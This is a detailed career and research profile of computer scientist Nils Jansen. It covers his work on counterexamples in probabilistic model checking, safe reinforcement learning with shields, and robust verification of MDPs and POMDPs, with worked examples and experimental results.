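# Nils Jansen: career and research from probabilistic model checking in Aachen to the AI chair in Bochum

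## Aachen: a doctorate on finding errors in probabilistic systems

Nils Jansen (born 1982 in Simmerath, Germany) is a computer scientist who works on mathematical guarantees for systems that act under uncertainty, especially those that learn by trial and error. He studied and earned his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University. According to Ruhr University Bochum, he then spent a year in Aachen as a postdoctoral researcher and moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016. He became an assistant professor at Radboud University in Nijmegen in 2017 and an associate professor in 2022, and he has held the Chair of Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods in Bochum since November 2023. He has also been a professor in Nijmegen since 1 September 2025, according to Radboud University's *Nils Jansen appointed Professor of Safe and Dependable Artificial Intelligence*.

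### Model checking and chance

Jansen trained in formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems instead of testing for them. Each test covers one scenario, and there are too many scenarios to test them all. In model checking, an engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and a property it should have, and an algorithm checks whether the property holds for all behaviours of the model. The simplest models are graphs, with nodes for the system's states and arrows for the possible steps between them. Suppose the system should never enter an unsafe state. If the graph contains a path to one, the algorithm returns that path as a counterexample. The counterexample shows that the model violates the property, and the engineer can use it to trace the fault. In his doctoral thesis, *Counterexamples in Probabilistic Verification* (2015), Jansen cites a remark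 by Edmund Clarke, one of the founders of model checking, that some people use the method only for its counterexamples.

Plain graphs leave out chance, but much real behaviour depends on it. Networks lose messages, components fail, and some algorithms toss coins. In a Markov chain, chance picks the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Properties bound a probability or an expected cost, for instance "the network delivers a message with probability at least 99.9%", and probabilistic model checking decides whether the bound holds. For a Markov chain, this means solving linear equations. The unknown x(s) is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from state s. It is 1 if s is itself unsafe and 0 if no path leads from s to an unsafe state. Otherwise, x(s) = Σ P(s, t) · x(t), where the sum runs over all states t and P(s, t) is the probability of a step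 from s to t.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with choices. In each state, an agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of the next state. A policy, called a "scheduler" in the thesis, is a rule that tells the agent which action to take, given what it has seen. Fixing a policy turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. An upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state holds for the MDP only if it holds under every policy, so the equations now take the maximum over the available actions in each state.

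Much of Jansen's later work depends on two ideas that are not part of the thesis. The first is the partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent sees only signals about the state. A robot's camera, for example, may show the same picture in two different corridors, so a good policy may have to remember what came before. The second is reinforcement learning, which does not assume that the probabilities have been specified. The agent tries out actions, receives rewards and improves its policy from that experience.

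### Studies and supervision

Jansen studied computer science in Aachen from 2002 to 2009, with a minor in business administration, and began his doctoral work in 2009, according to his *Personal Info about Nils Jansen*. His 2008 diploma thesis, listed in RWTH Aachen University's *Publications*, was titled *Automaton-definable Tree Relations with Cardinality Constraints*, which suggests that he started working on probability only with the doctorate.

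Jansen began his doctorate under Erika Ábrahám, whom he thanks in the acknowledgements as his supervisor, and he recalls helping to set up her Theory of Hybrid Systems group. He thanks Joost-Pieter Katoen as his second supervisor and for the chance to continue his research in the MOVES group (Software Modeling and Verification). Katoen had taken over that chair in October 2005, according to *33 Years at i2 and Beyond* (Noll, 2024). Bernd Becker of the University of Freiburg was the third examiner. The oral examination took place on 26 March 2015, and Jansen passed the doctorate summa cum laude, according to Radboud University.

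Much of the money came from the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funded a project called CEBug from 2010 to 2013, with one team in Aachen and one in Freiburg. According to RWTH Aachen University, when a probabilistic system broke a bound, the available algorithms returned the probability but no counterexample, and the project set out to close that gap. Jansen also belonged to AlgoSyn, a DFG research training group in Aachen, and sat on its steering committee from March 2010 to October 2011. Between 2010 and 2013 he often visited Freiburg to work with Becker and Ralf Wimmer. Ábrahám, Katoen and Wimmer co-wrote all eleven peer-reviewed papers on which the thesis is based, and Becker co-wrote ten of them.

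### When no single path proves the error

In an ordinary graph, one path to an unsafe state is enough to show that the system can fail. Showing that a system exceeds a probability bound may take many paths, because each can have a small probability while their total exceeds the bound. For example, a Markov chain with three states starts in s0. At each step from s0, it stays there with probability 0.5, moves to a harmless state with probability 0.25 or moves to an unsafe state with probability 0.25. It never leaves the harmless or the unsafe state. The probability x of reaching the unsafe state from s0 satisfies x = 0.5x + 0.25, so x = 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

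The direct path to the unsafe state has probability 0.25, the path that first loops once has 0.125, the next one has 0.0625, and the n most probable paths add up to 0.5 · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ). If the probability of reaching the unsafe state must be at most 0.4, three paths are enough to refute the property, with a total of 0.4375. For a bound of 0.49, it takes six. If the probability must be below 0.5, the chain violates the property, but no finite set of paths adds up to 0.5. Jansen opens the thesis with a chain of the same shape and slightly different numbers.

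Tingting Han and Katoen had already worked out how to find the smallest set of paths. They replaced each probability with its negative logarithm, so that multiplying probabilities along a path becomes adding lengths. The most probable path is then the shortest, and a standard algorithm finds paths in order of increasing length until their total probability is large enough. This search never stops on the example with the strict bound. It does stop with other bounds, but a realistic model can require exponentially more paths than it has states, and an engineer learns little from the list because many of the paths differ only in how often they go round the same loop.

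The thesis replaces the list of paths with a part of the model. In the example, this part keeps s0, its loop and the arrow to the unsafe state, but leaves out the harmless state. The probabilities of the transitions from s0 then sum to only 0.75, which Jansen's definitions permit. The equation for s0 has not changed, so this two-state fragment still reaches the unsafe state with probability 0.5 and breaks the bound by itself. Jansen calls such a fragment a critical subsystem. It represents all the paths inside it, even if there are infinitely many, and never has more states than the original model. One of his examples has nine states and reaches its target with probability 0.9175, where the property allows 0.4. Four of those states are enough to exceed that bound, with a probability of about 0.417.

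The same method works for lower bounds. A network that should deliver a message with probability at least 99.9% fails if it has a more than 0.1% chance of reaching states from which delivery is no longer possible. A critical subsystem for reaching those states is a counterexample to the original property.

### Four ways to a counterexample

The first of the thesis's four contributions is a model-checking algorithm that removes loops in advance. A strongly connected component is a set of states in which every state can reach every other, so the loops of a graph lie inside such components. The algorithm finds the components, sets aside the states through which paths enter them, looks for smaller components in what remains, and repeats this until only single states are left. Then it works outwards, computing the probability of leaving each component by each exit and replacing the component's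 interior with direct arrows. In the three-state example, the loop at s0 disappears, leaving one arrow to the harmless state and one to the unsafe state, each with probability 0.5. Jansen and Ábrahám had the basic idea while they were still getting to know the subject, and Ábrahám is the first author of the 2010 paper.

The algorithm had mixed success against existing model checkers. On a model of a file-transfer protocol with 43,013 states, it took 1.87 seconds, compared with 6.49 seconds for PRISM, the widely used tool from Oxford. On a 68,740-state model of Crowds, a protocol for anonymous web browsing, it took 19.72 seconds, compared with 0.28 for PRISM. Jansen developed the method mainly to prepare for the counterexample search, where the nested components are more useful than speed.

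It did better on chains whose probabilities are not yet known. If s0 leads to the harmless state with probability a, to the unsafe state with probability b, and otherwise stays put, the probability of reaching the unsafe state is b/(a + b), a fraction of two polynomials. In larger models such fractions grow quickly, and a program has to keep cancelling common factors, which is slow. The team therefore stored the polynomials in factorised form. On the parametric version of the 68,740-state Crowds model, this method took 8.78 seconds, while PARAM, the only other public tool at the time, took 2,695. PARAM remained faster on models of redundant logic gates that contain no loops. Jansen is the first author of this work, which he wrote with Florian Corzilius, Matthias Volk, Wimmer, Ábrahám, Katoen and Becker.

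The thesis next describes two ways to search for critical subsystems using paths. Global search takes the most probable paths in order, as Han and Katoen did, but adds their states to a growing subsystem and checks after each step whether the subsystem breaks the bound. The subsystem includes the loops among its states, so the search doesn't have to count the rounds of a loop one by one. In the three-state example, it succeeds after a single path. Fragment search extends the subsystem with short, probable pieces of path that start and end at states already in it.

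Both procedures can start on the abstract graph that the component algorithm produces and expand only the relevant parts. The team implemented this in COMICS, a program of about 20,000 lines of code with a graphical interface in which the user chooses which abstract state to expand. When the program chose automatically, it worked best expanding about √n of n abstract states at a time. Jansen was the main developer, with help from several students, and is the first author of the 2012 tool paper. He notes on his later Nijmegen page that COMICS is no longer maintained.

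Very large models have too many states to store separately. The team moved the search to binary decision diagrams, which encode each state as a string of bits and store whole sets of states as a compact graph of yes-or-no decisions about those bits. Jansen started this line of work, inspired by Wimmer's earlier results. In the largest experiment, the team searched a Crowds model with more than 10¹⁶ states for a counterexample to a bound of 0.2 on the probability that corrupt members identify the sender of a message. Fragment search found a critical subsystem of 76,007 states in 2,972 seconds, using less than 873 megabytes of memory. Tools that list states one by one could not fit the model on a hard disk. The result depends on the protocol's regular structure, which the diagrams compress well, and 76,007 states are still far more than a person can read.

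The third contribution aimed to produce smaller counterexamples. Jansen traces it to a discussion at Dagstuhl, the German meeting centre for computer scientists. Wimmer did the initial work and is the first author of the resulting 2012 paper. The team used general-purpose solvers to find the smallest critical subsystem. An SMT solver decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic has a solution, so the team combined it with a binary search over the number of states to find the minimum. A solver for mixed integer linear programs (MILP) minimises the number directly. Each state has a 0-or-1 variable for whether it belongs to the subsystem and a real variable for the probability of reaching the target inside the subsystem. Linear inequalities link these variables, and the solver looks for the fewest states with which the probability still exceeds the bound. The MILP version was orders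 of magnitude faster.

Two Crowds models show how long it takes to find an exact minimum. The times are in seconds, and DiPro is a rival tool by Husain Aljazzar, Stefan Leue and colleagues.

| Method | Model with 3,515 states, bound 0.23 | Model with 18,817 states, bound 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| MILP solver | 732 states (proven minimum), 1.50 | no result within an hour; minimum is at least 2,298 states |
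| COMICS, fragment search | 900 states, 1.41 | 3,260 states, 49.01 |
| COMICS, global search | 1,071 states, 0.52 | 5,248 states, 15.06 |
| DiPro, best-first search | 2,669 states, 12.01 | 10,793 states, 93.30 |

The comparison is a little unfair to DiPro, which generates states only as its search reaches them, whereas the other programs start with the whole model. Measured against the exact minimum, the fragment search result was less than a quarter too large on the smaller model. Finding the minimum is NP-hard for MDPs, so no efficient algorithm is known. Size alone does not predict the difficulty. For a coin-flipping protocol, the solver needed 0.22 seconds on a version with 144 states, but 1,683 seconds on one with 272 states to establish a minimum of 15 states.

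Engineers don't specify the states of a minimal subsystem directly. They write short programs in a modelling language such as PRISM's, made up of commands that each fire under some condition, and a few dozen commands may generate millions of states. The last contribution, Wimmer's idea that he and Jansen worked out together, therefore locates the error in the commands. The method labels every transition of the model with the commands that produced it, then uses the MILP solver to find the smallest set of commands whose transitions are enough to form a critical subsystem. Repairing the model requires changing at least one command in that set. For a model of the IEEE 802.3 network protocol with 7,958 states, the solver found a set of 36 commands and proved it minimal in 77 seconds. In several other cases it found a small set within the ten-minute limit but could not prove that no smaller one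 existed. In his conclusion, Jansen leaves open how an engineer should use such a counterexample for debugging.

### PROPhESY and the postdoctoral year

After the examination Jansen stayed in Katoen's group for about a year. His page from that time, *Nils Jansen*, lists parameter synthesis, probabilistic programs and controller synthesis as his interests. Parameter synthesis continues the work on unknown probabilities by finding the parameter values for which a property holds. In the small example, the probability of reaching the unsafe state is b/(a + b), so keeping it to at most 0.1 means that b must not exceed a/9. In a model with many parameters the formulas are long and the region of good values can have a complicated shape, so finding it requires a dedicated tool.

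The group presented that tool, PROPhESY, in 2015 at CAV, a leading conference on verification. Christian Dehnert is the first author, followed by Sebastian Junges, Jansen, Corzilius, Volk, Harold Bruintjes, Katoen and Ábrahám. According to Jansen, a later extension called parameter lifting made the method scale much better for Markov chains and handled MDPs with parameters soundly. Work on the topic continued after Jansen left Aachen, and Junges defended his dissertation, *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, under Katoen in February 2020, according to *Sebastian Junges*.

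Jansen began working on probabilistic programs, which make random choices, at the beginning of 2014. In 2016 he was first author of a paper on bounded model checking for such programs. One co-author, Lukas Westhofen, had written a thesis on a closely related subject under Jansen's supervision. Tim Quatmann's thesis on counterexamples for expected rewards also led to a paper of the same title in 2015, with Quatmann as first author and the Aachen and Freiburg colleagues as co-authors.

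In the conclusion of the thesis, Jansen asked whether a counterexample that shows undesired behaviour could help improve a robot. In 2015, Shashank Pathak, Ábrahám, Jansen, Armando Tacchella and Katoen published a greedy method for repairing stochastic models, which automatically changes a faulty model until a given property holds. A year later, Jansen co-wrote a paper with first author Francesco Leofante, Ábrahám, Tacchella and Simone Vuotto on how a humanoid robot can stand up safely.

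## Austin: the turn to safe reinforcement learning and shields

Before Jansen moved to the University of Texas at Austin in 2016, he was already working with Ufuk Topcu, who studies autonomous systems there. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015), which Topcu co-wrote, dates from October 2015, when Jansen was still in Aachen. It shows how a robot can learn by trial and error without taking unacceptable risks, and it appeared at the TACAS conference in 2016. Topcu also co-wrote three of the four publications that Jansen lists for 2017. One of them, with Murat Cubuktepe, is about shared control, in which a human and an autonomous system steer together.

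### Safe choices first, learning second

In the 2015 paper's main example, a robot has to cross a grid while a janitor moves around at random. The team has an MDP of the robot's and the janitor's movements, so an algorithm can compute the probability of a collision in advance. It cannot compute the fuel consumption, because the robot learns how much fuel a surface requires only by driving over it. Ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually find a fuel-efficient route, but while learning it would also try moves that end in collisions.

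The team therefore first computes a permissive policy, which allows a set of actions in each state instead of picking one. A permissive policy is safe if the probability of a collision stays within a bound λ however the robot chooses among the allowed actions. A policy that allows every action found in some safe policy can still be unsafe. In a small example from the paper with a bound of 0.3, an agent chooses between actions a and b in one state and between c and d in another. Taking both a and c leads to the bad state with probability 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. A safe permissive policy therefore has to drop either a or c, although each occurs in some safe policy.

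The number of such conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of states, so the algorithm doesn't try to describe all safe policies at once. It repeats four steps:

1. An SMT solver looks for a new safe permissive policy. Each action has a yes-or-no variable for whether the policy allows it, and each state s has a variable p(s) for the highest probability of reaching a bad state from there. For every allowed action a, the formula requires p(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, t) · p(t), where the sum runs over all states t. In the initial state, p must be at most λ.
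2. The robot explores, taking only allowed actions. It uses Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps an estimate of the long-run cost of each action in each state. The estimates start out too optimistic, which draws the robot towards actions it hasn't tried, and it records the actual costs.
3. The algorithm computes the cheapest policy in the whole MDP, whether safe or not, using the recorded costs and the lowest possible cost for every untried action. No safe policy can cost less than this.
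4. If the learned policy is cheap enough, or as cheap as the lower bound from step 3, the search ends. Otherwise it starts again and excludes the policies it has already covered.

In the worst case the loop goes through all safe policies, so it eventually finds the best one. On a 5-by-5 grid with 625 states, the first permissive policy already contained the optimum, with an expected cost of 88.6, but the lower bound was 84, so the algorithm could not confirm that this policy was optimal. Computing the next permissive policy took about twice as long and changed neither number. The method did worse with an explorer robot that must stay in radio contact. After seven rounds on a model with 1,495 states, the largest in the experiments, its best policy had an expected cost of 78.2, compared with an optimum of 72.9. The lower bound was only 0.42, because a robot that never communicates uses hardly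 any energy.

### Unknown probabilities

The method also requires exact transition probabilities, which engineers often don't have. PROPhESY, the tool from Aachen, computes a formula in the unknown parameters. This approach works for models with millions of states but only a few parameters. After Jansen moved to Austin, he worked with Cubuktepe and colleagues on *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs* (2017), which finds suitable parameter values without computing the formula. The US Air Force, Army and Navy research offices were among the funders of this work.

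The team treats both the parameters and the probabilities of reaching the target, here an unsafe state, as unknowns in one optimisation problem. If state s leads to t with an unknown probability p and otherwise to u, then x(s) = p · x(t) + (1 − p) · x(u), where x(s) is the probability of reaching an unsafe state from s. This equation multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is not convex. Convex problems are much easier to solve because any locally best solution is also the best overall. The team writes q for 1 − p, requires p + q ≤ 1 and relaxes the equation to x(s) ≥ p · x(t) + q · x(u). This yields a geometric program, which a solver can convert into a convex problem. Instead of the original objective, the team minimises a sum of terms such as 1/p and 1/q, which pushes p + q up to exactly 1. Because of the inequality, x may be higher than the true probability but never lower, so if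 x meets the safety bound, the true probability does too. A second stage returns to the original objective and improves the solution through a series of local approximations, although it may miss the best values overall.

On a 156-state model of dice rolls with up to eight parameters, the convex method took less than a second each time. PROPhESY exceeded the 100-second limit at four parameters. On a file-transfer protocol with 112,646 states, the convex method took 479 seconds, while the SMT solver Z3 found no answer within 90 minutes. Z3 was faster on models of redundant logic gates, taking 11 seconds on the largest, compared with 106 for the convex method. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues later used related techniques in *Convex Optimization for Parameter Synthesis in MDPs* (2021) to plan how a satellite avoids collisions, in a model with hundreds of thousands of states and tens of thousands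 of parameters. Choosing good parameter values only makes sense if a designer controls them. If they depend on the environment, the policy has to work for all plausible values. Jansen took up this problem, that of robust MDPs, in Nijmegen.

### Shields with absolute guarantees

A shield separates safety from learning more cleanly than the four-step loop, because it works with any learning algorithm. Roderick Bloem and Bettina Könighofer of Graz University of Technology had developed shields with colleagues for reactive systems, programs that continually respond to their surroundings. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) then used shields to protect a learning agent. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018, and its co-authors included Könighofer and Topcu but not Jansen.

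Their shield enforces a property written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a system behaves over time, such as "the drone never hits a building". To compute the shield, an algorithm treats the environment as an opponent. It first marks the unsafe states as dangerous, then repeatedly adds states from which the environment can force the agent into a dangerous state, until there are none left to add. The shield blocks any action that could lead from a safe state to a dangerous one. It can either give the agent a list of allowed actions beforehand (a pre-shield) or replace an unsafe action after the agent has picked it (a post-shield).

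Such a shield rules out the bad event entirely if the model is correct. But it treats a one-in-a-million accident like a certain one, and no such shield exists where every action carries some small risk.

### The probabilistic shield

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2020), Jansen, Könighofer, Junges, Alexandru Serban and Bloem replaced the yes-or-no judgement with probabilities. They released the paper in July 2018, when Jansen was already in Nijmegen, and it became an invited paper at the CONCUR conference in 2020. Their examples were the arcade game PAC-MAN, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, and a simulated warehouse with forklifts.

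The team starts by building a model. It observes each ghost in small mazes and counts how often it chooses each direction, depending on roughly where the player is, for instance near or far, north or south. The team turns these counts into probabilities, which carry over to larger mazes. Together with the maze, the probabilities form an MDP whose states record where the player and ghosts are and whose turn it is. The full game has around 10⁵⁰ states because each dot may or may not still be there. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the team omits them, which leaves about 10¹² states.

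A model checker then computes a risk for each action in each state, defined as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes this action and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. In the experiments it looks only ten steps ahead, partly because errors in the learned ghost behaviour add up over time. A shield with threshold δ, a number between 0 and 1, allows an action a if

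δ · risk(a) ≤ the risk of the safest action in that state.

For δ above 0, an allowed action may therefore be at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one. Suppose a forklift can wait, turn left or turn right, with risks of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10. With δ = 0.5, multiplying the risks by δ gives 0.01, 0.015 and 0.05. The first two are below 0.02, the risk of the safest action, so the shield allows waiting and turning left but blocks the right turn. With δ = 0.8, the product for the left turn is 0.024, so the shield allows only waiting. With δ = 0.1, it allows all three. The learning algorithm is free to choose among the allowed actions based on reward.

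Because the threshold is relative, the shield always leaves at least one action, but it can also allow very risky ones. If the three risks were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, a shield with δ = 0.5 would still permit the action with a 50% risk. If the safest action has no risk, any δ above 0 blocks every action that carries any risk. The shield keeps the risks in a lookup table, so the team can change δ while the agent is running. If the agent stops making progress, they lower δ for a while.

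In PAC-MAN, the player gains 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses one point per step and 500 for being caught. The team trained the same Q-learning agent with and without a shield for 300 games per maze. The table shows averages over training.

| Maze and number of ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
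| 9 × 7, one ghost | −359.6 | 535.3 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6, two ghosts | −195.6 | 253.9 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10, three ghosts | −220.8 | −40.5 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25, four ghosts | −129.3 | 339.9 | 0% | 0% |

The shield improved the score in every maze, but in the largest one the agent never won. Ten steps of lookahead are too few to detect that several ghosts are closing in from different sides. Computing the shield for that maze took 269,426 runs of the model checker and about five and a half hours on one processor core. In the warehouse, the team shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where forklifts get in each other's way. The agent succeeded in 16% of episodes without a shield, 31% with two shielded crossings, and 71% with eight.

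The collaboration with Graz continued. *Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an overview by Könighofer, Lorber and colleagues, compares three types of shields. In 2021, Jansen co-wrote a paper with Stefan Pranger, Könighofer, Bloem and others on shields that adapt under uncertainty.

### Shields for agents that cannot see the state

In PAC-MAN the agent sees the whole maze, but a robot with a limited sensor range may not know exactly where it is, which calls for a POMDP. Carr, Jansen, Junges and Topcu built shields for this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), which appeared at AAAI in 2023.

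The shield keeps track of every state the agent might be in, given its past actions and observations. It allows an action only if, whatever the agent observes next, some policy can still avoid all bad states and reach the goal with probability 1. The guarantee is again absolute, with no threshold for acceptable risk. The team therefore needs to know only which transitions are possible, not their exact probabilities. If the shield only has to avoid bad states, the model may even include transitions that do not exist in reality, but leaving out a real one voids the guarantee.

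The team tested five deep reinforcement learning algorithms on six small grid worlds, with tasks such as dodging patrolling robots or saving fuel. With the algorithm REINFORCE, an agent without a shield broke the safety rule in 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes on average, and another 1,023 times after training, while an agent with a shield never broke it. The shield also made learning faster in most of the worlds, because an agent that doesn't crash reaches the goal more often and so gets a reward to learn from. In a maze of traps, an agent moving at random crashed after about 12 steps without the shield, but reached the goal after about 47 steps with it.

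Carr and his co-authors also removed the shield after 1,000 episodes. When they switched it off suddenly, the agent committed 1,867 violations during training and 502 afterwards. When they instead applied it with gradually decreasing probability, the agent committed 27 and 5. So the agent had learned to imitate the shield, though not perfectly. In a world called Evade, shielding made hardly any difference to the reward. A shield keeps the agent out of danger but does not lead it to the goal, so a random agent with the shield reached the goal in only 8% of Evade episodes.

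### What the guarantees cover

In November 2025, Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Pranger published a survey of the approach, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*. They list its benefits and drawbacks. The main benefit they see is safety during training and deployment, and another is faster learning when rewards are rare. A shield doesn't interfere as long as the agent acts safely, and an algorithm that converges to a good policy on MDPs will also converge with a fixed shield.

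However, a shield is only as good as its model. A shield that keeps a drone out of every state marked "collision" cannot ensure that the drone's camera recognises an obstacle. Blocking actions can also slow learning, since an agent may learn something useful from unsafe states. Realistic models can be too large to analyse, even after engineers remove everything irrelevant to safety.

In one of the survey's demonstrations, a simulated drone delivered packages between buildings while gusts pushed it off course with a probability of 5%. The shields limited the risk over the next 20 steps to 0, 3 or 5%. Lower limits led to fewer violations during training. With a limit of 3 or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with the 0% shield, which sent it on a long detour around the buildings.

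These limits are absolute, unlike the relative threshold of 2018, but the two definitions share a weakness. In both, the shield rates an action on the assumption that the agent will make the safest choices from then on. At the next step, it makes the same assumption again without counting the risk already taken. A series of bad choices can therefore lead to an accident with high probability, as Jansen and colleagues had pointed out in the earlier paper and Könighofer and colleagues illustrate with their own example. The permissive policies of 2015 bound the total risk, but they are harder to compute and tend to be overcautious.

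*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, May 2026), whose five authors include Junges but not Jansen, shows that a shield can let an agent exceed a limit on total risk. In its example, the agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can move on safely or take an action that leads to the bad state with probability 0.1. In the third, it faces an unavoidable risk of 0.1. The total risk is 0.1 if the agent plays safe, 1 − 0.9² = 0.19 if it takes one risky action, and 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271 if it takes both. The limit is 0.2. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows the risky action in the first state because 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 is less than 0.1. It allows the risky action in the second state for the same reason, so an agent that takes both exceeds the limit without the shield ever intervening.

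The team proves that this can happen for every δ and every limit strictly between 0 and 1. In some models, the shield also blocks an agent that has done nothing an unsafe policy would do. The 2018 shield guarantees only that each allowed action is at most 1/δ times as risky as the safest one, provided that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. These problems do not affect shields with absolute guarantees.

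When the limit on the probability of an accident is strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can guarantee safety and also leave every safe policy alone. For example, a coin toss might send the agent to one of two rooms, each with a button that causes an accident, with the limit set at 0.5. An agent that would press the button in only one of the rooms is safe, but one that would press it in both is not. The shield can't distinguish these agents because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the other room. If it blocks the button in either room, it interferes with a safe agent that would press only that button, and if it allows both buttons, it lets the unsafe agent through.

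Heck and colleagues give priority to safety. Their new shields take the agent's history into account and start by allowing only the safest actions. They then go through recorded behaviour and add one choice at a time, as long as even the worst agent the shield would allow stays within a set limit on the probability of reaching a bad state. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 0.2, an unshielded agent reached a bad state with probability 0.24. A shield with absolute guarantees reduced this to 0 but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. A variant of the 2018 shield that compares differences instead of ratios blocked nothing. The new shield allowed 66% of choices and kept the probability at 0.2. The original 2018 definition was too strict in these tests because every test model had a policy without any risk, and in that case the definition blocks all risky actions.

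The new shields use more memory, up to about 430 megabytes in the tests, and may need tens of thousands of recorded choices before they become much more permissive. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall of Imperial College London have proposed a different method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It is designed to scale better than the linear programming that strict guarantees often rely on. The guarantees of Heck and his co-authors hold only if the engineer knows the whole MDP, including its probabilities.

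## Nijmegen: a research group on uncertainty

Jansen joined the Department of Software Science at Radboud University on the tenure track. In February 2021, he announced on his website that he had received tenure early. By the time he moved to Bochum in late 2023, he had won an ERC grant and built up his own group. He kept a part-time position in Nijmegen after the move.

Much of the group's work deals with models whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. In early 2020 the Dutch Research Council (NWO) funded Jansen's proposal to compute provably correct policies for POMDPs with uncertain probabilities. According to Radboud University (2026), Marnix Suilen joined this project as a doctoral student in August 2020, after writing a student thesis with Jansen on uncertain MDPs. Thom Badings began his doctorate in Nijmegen a month later. Thiago D. Simão was a postdoctoral researcher there before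 moving to Eindhoven University of Technology. Badings defended his thesis, *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems*, cum laude in March 2025, and it won the ETAPS Doctoral Dissertation Award and other prizes. Suilen defended his in September 2025. Jansen also co-supervised Steven Carr in Austin. Carr was first author on the paper about shields for agents that cannot see the state.

Three senior researchers worked with the group on several of its papers. Mariëlle Stoelinga, who studies risk management for high-tech systems, is a colleague in Nijmegen. Alessandro Abate and David Parker work at the University of Oxford. Parker, who was previously in Birmingham, is one of the developers of the model checker PRISM.

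### Guarantees for every plausible probability

Engineers often estimate a model's probabilities from data. If a drone lands safely in 80 out of 100 trials, they may enter 0.80 into the model, although the true value could well be 0.75 or 0.85. A property that a model checker proves using 0.80 may then not hold for the real drone. The group's central idea is that a guarantee should hold for every value consistent with the data.

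This idea separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is chance in the world, such as a gust of wind, and more data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing how often gusts occur, and more data can reduce it. An ordinary MDP covers only aleatoric uncertainty. A robust MDP, also called an uncertain MDP, covers both by giving a set of possible values, usually an interval, for each probability. It represents all the ordinary MDPs whose probabilities lie in those sets.

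The worst-case value of a policy is the lowest probability of success it has in any of these MDPs. A robust policy makes this value as high as possible:

max over policies π of (min over allowed probabilities P of the chance that π succeeds under P).

Suppose an agent has to choose between two actions. Action A has an estimated success probability of 0.80, but based on the data, the true value could be anywhere between 0.60 and 0.95. Action B has an estimate of 0.75 and a range from 0.70 to 0.80. A has the higher estimate, but the robust policy picks B because its worst case is 0.70, compared with 0.60 for A. The agent gives up five percentage points of success probability if both estimates are correct, and at least 15 if A's true probability is 0.95.

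In a model with many states, an algorithm treats the unknown probabilities as the choice of an opponent. In each state, the agent picks the action with the highest value, and for each action the opponent picks the allowed probabilities that minimize this value. The probabilities must add up to 1. For example, an action might lead to three states with success probabilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the intervals for reaching them might be [0.5, 0.8], [0.1, 0.3] and [0.1, 0.3]. The lower bounds add up to 0.7. The opponent adds 0.2 of the remaining 0.3 to the worst state, which brings it to its upper bound, and 0.1 to the middle one. The worst-case value is 0.5 · 1 + 0.2 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0 = 0.6.

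Robust MDPs are older than the Nijmegen group. In 2005, for example, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published a method for controlling them. Jansen and his colleagues worked on cases where the agent sees only part of the state, where the system moves continuously, or where the intervals still have to be learned.

### Uncertain POMDPs

Together with Cubuktepe and Topcu in Austin, Suilen and Jansen computed robust policies for POMDPs with probability intervals (*Robust Policy Synthesis for Uncertain POMDPs via Convex Optimization*, IJCAI 2020). One of the paper's examples is a system that advises pilots on how to avoid another aircraft, although its sensors sometimes misreport that aircraft's altitude and vertical speed.

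The team writes the task as an optimisation problem. Like the parameter problem from Austin, it is not convex, and it also has a separate set of constraints for each of the infinitely many allowed transition probabilities. The team handles the infinitely many constraints by checking only the corners of the convex, flat-sided shape that the valid probabilities form within a set of intervals. A policy that satisfies the constraints at every corner satisfies them everywhere in the shape. To handle the non-convexity, the algorithm solves a series of convex approximations, each built around the previous solution. After each round, it computes the exact worst-case value of the current policy and stops if that value meets the requirement.

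The aircraft model has 175,861 states. In the ordinary version, the sensors are right with probability 0.95. The table shows how many seconds the solver needed to find a policy that avoids a collision with the required probability.

| Required probability | Sensor accuracy exactly 0.95 | Between 0.90 and 0.95 | Between 0.75 and 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5.89 | 39.61 | 106.72 |
| 0.93 | 136.64 | 637.23 | 1,314.29 |
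| 0.95 | 274.43 | 1,475.70 | no policy within an hour |
| 0.97 | 339.78 | no policy within an hour | no policy within an hour |

Wider intervals slow the search and reduce the level of safety it can guarantee. The search can fail even when a suitable policy exists, because it can get stuck at a local optimum. In another example, on scheduling wireless traffic, wider intervals made each round take longer but did not change the number of rounds.

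The policies in this paper have no memory, although POMDPs often require it. *Robust Finite-State Controllers for Uncertain POMDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) added a small memory by using finite-state controllers, which have a fixed number of memory states. After each observation, the controller picks an action and updates its memory. The algorithm combines the controller's memory states with the states of the POMDP and then looks for a memoryless policy on this larger model.

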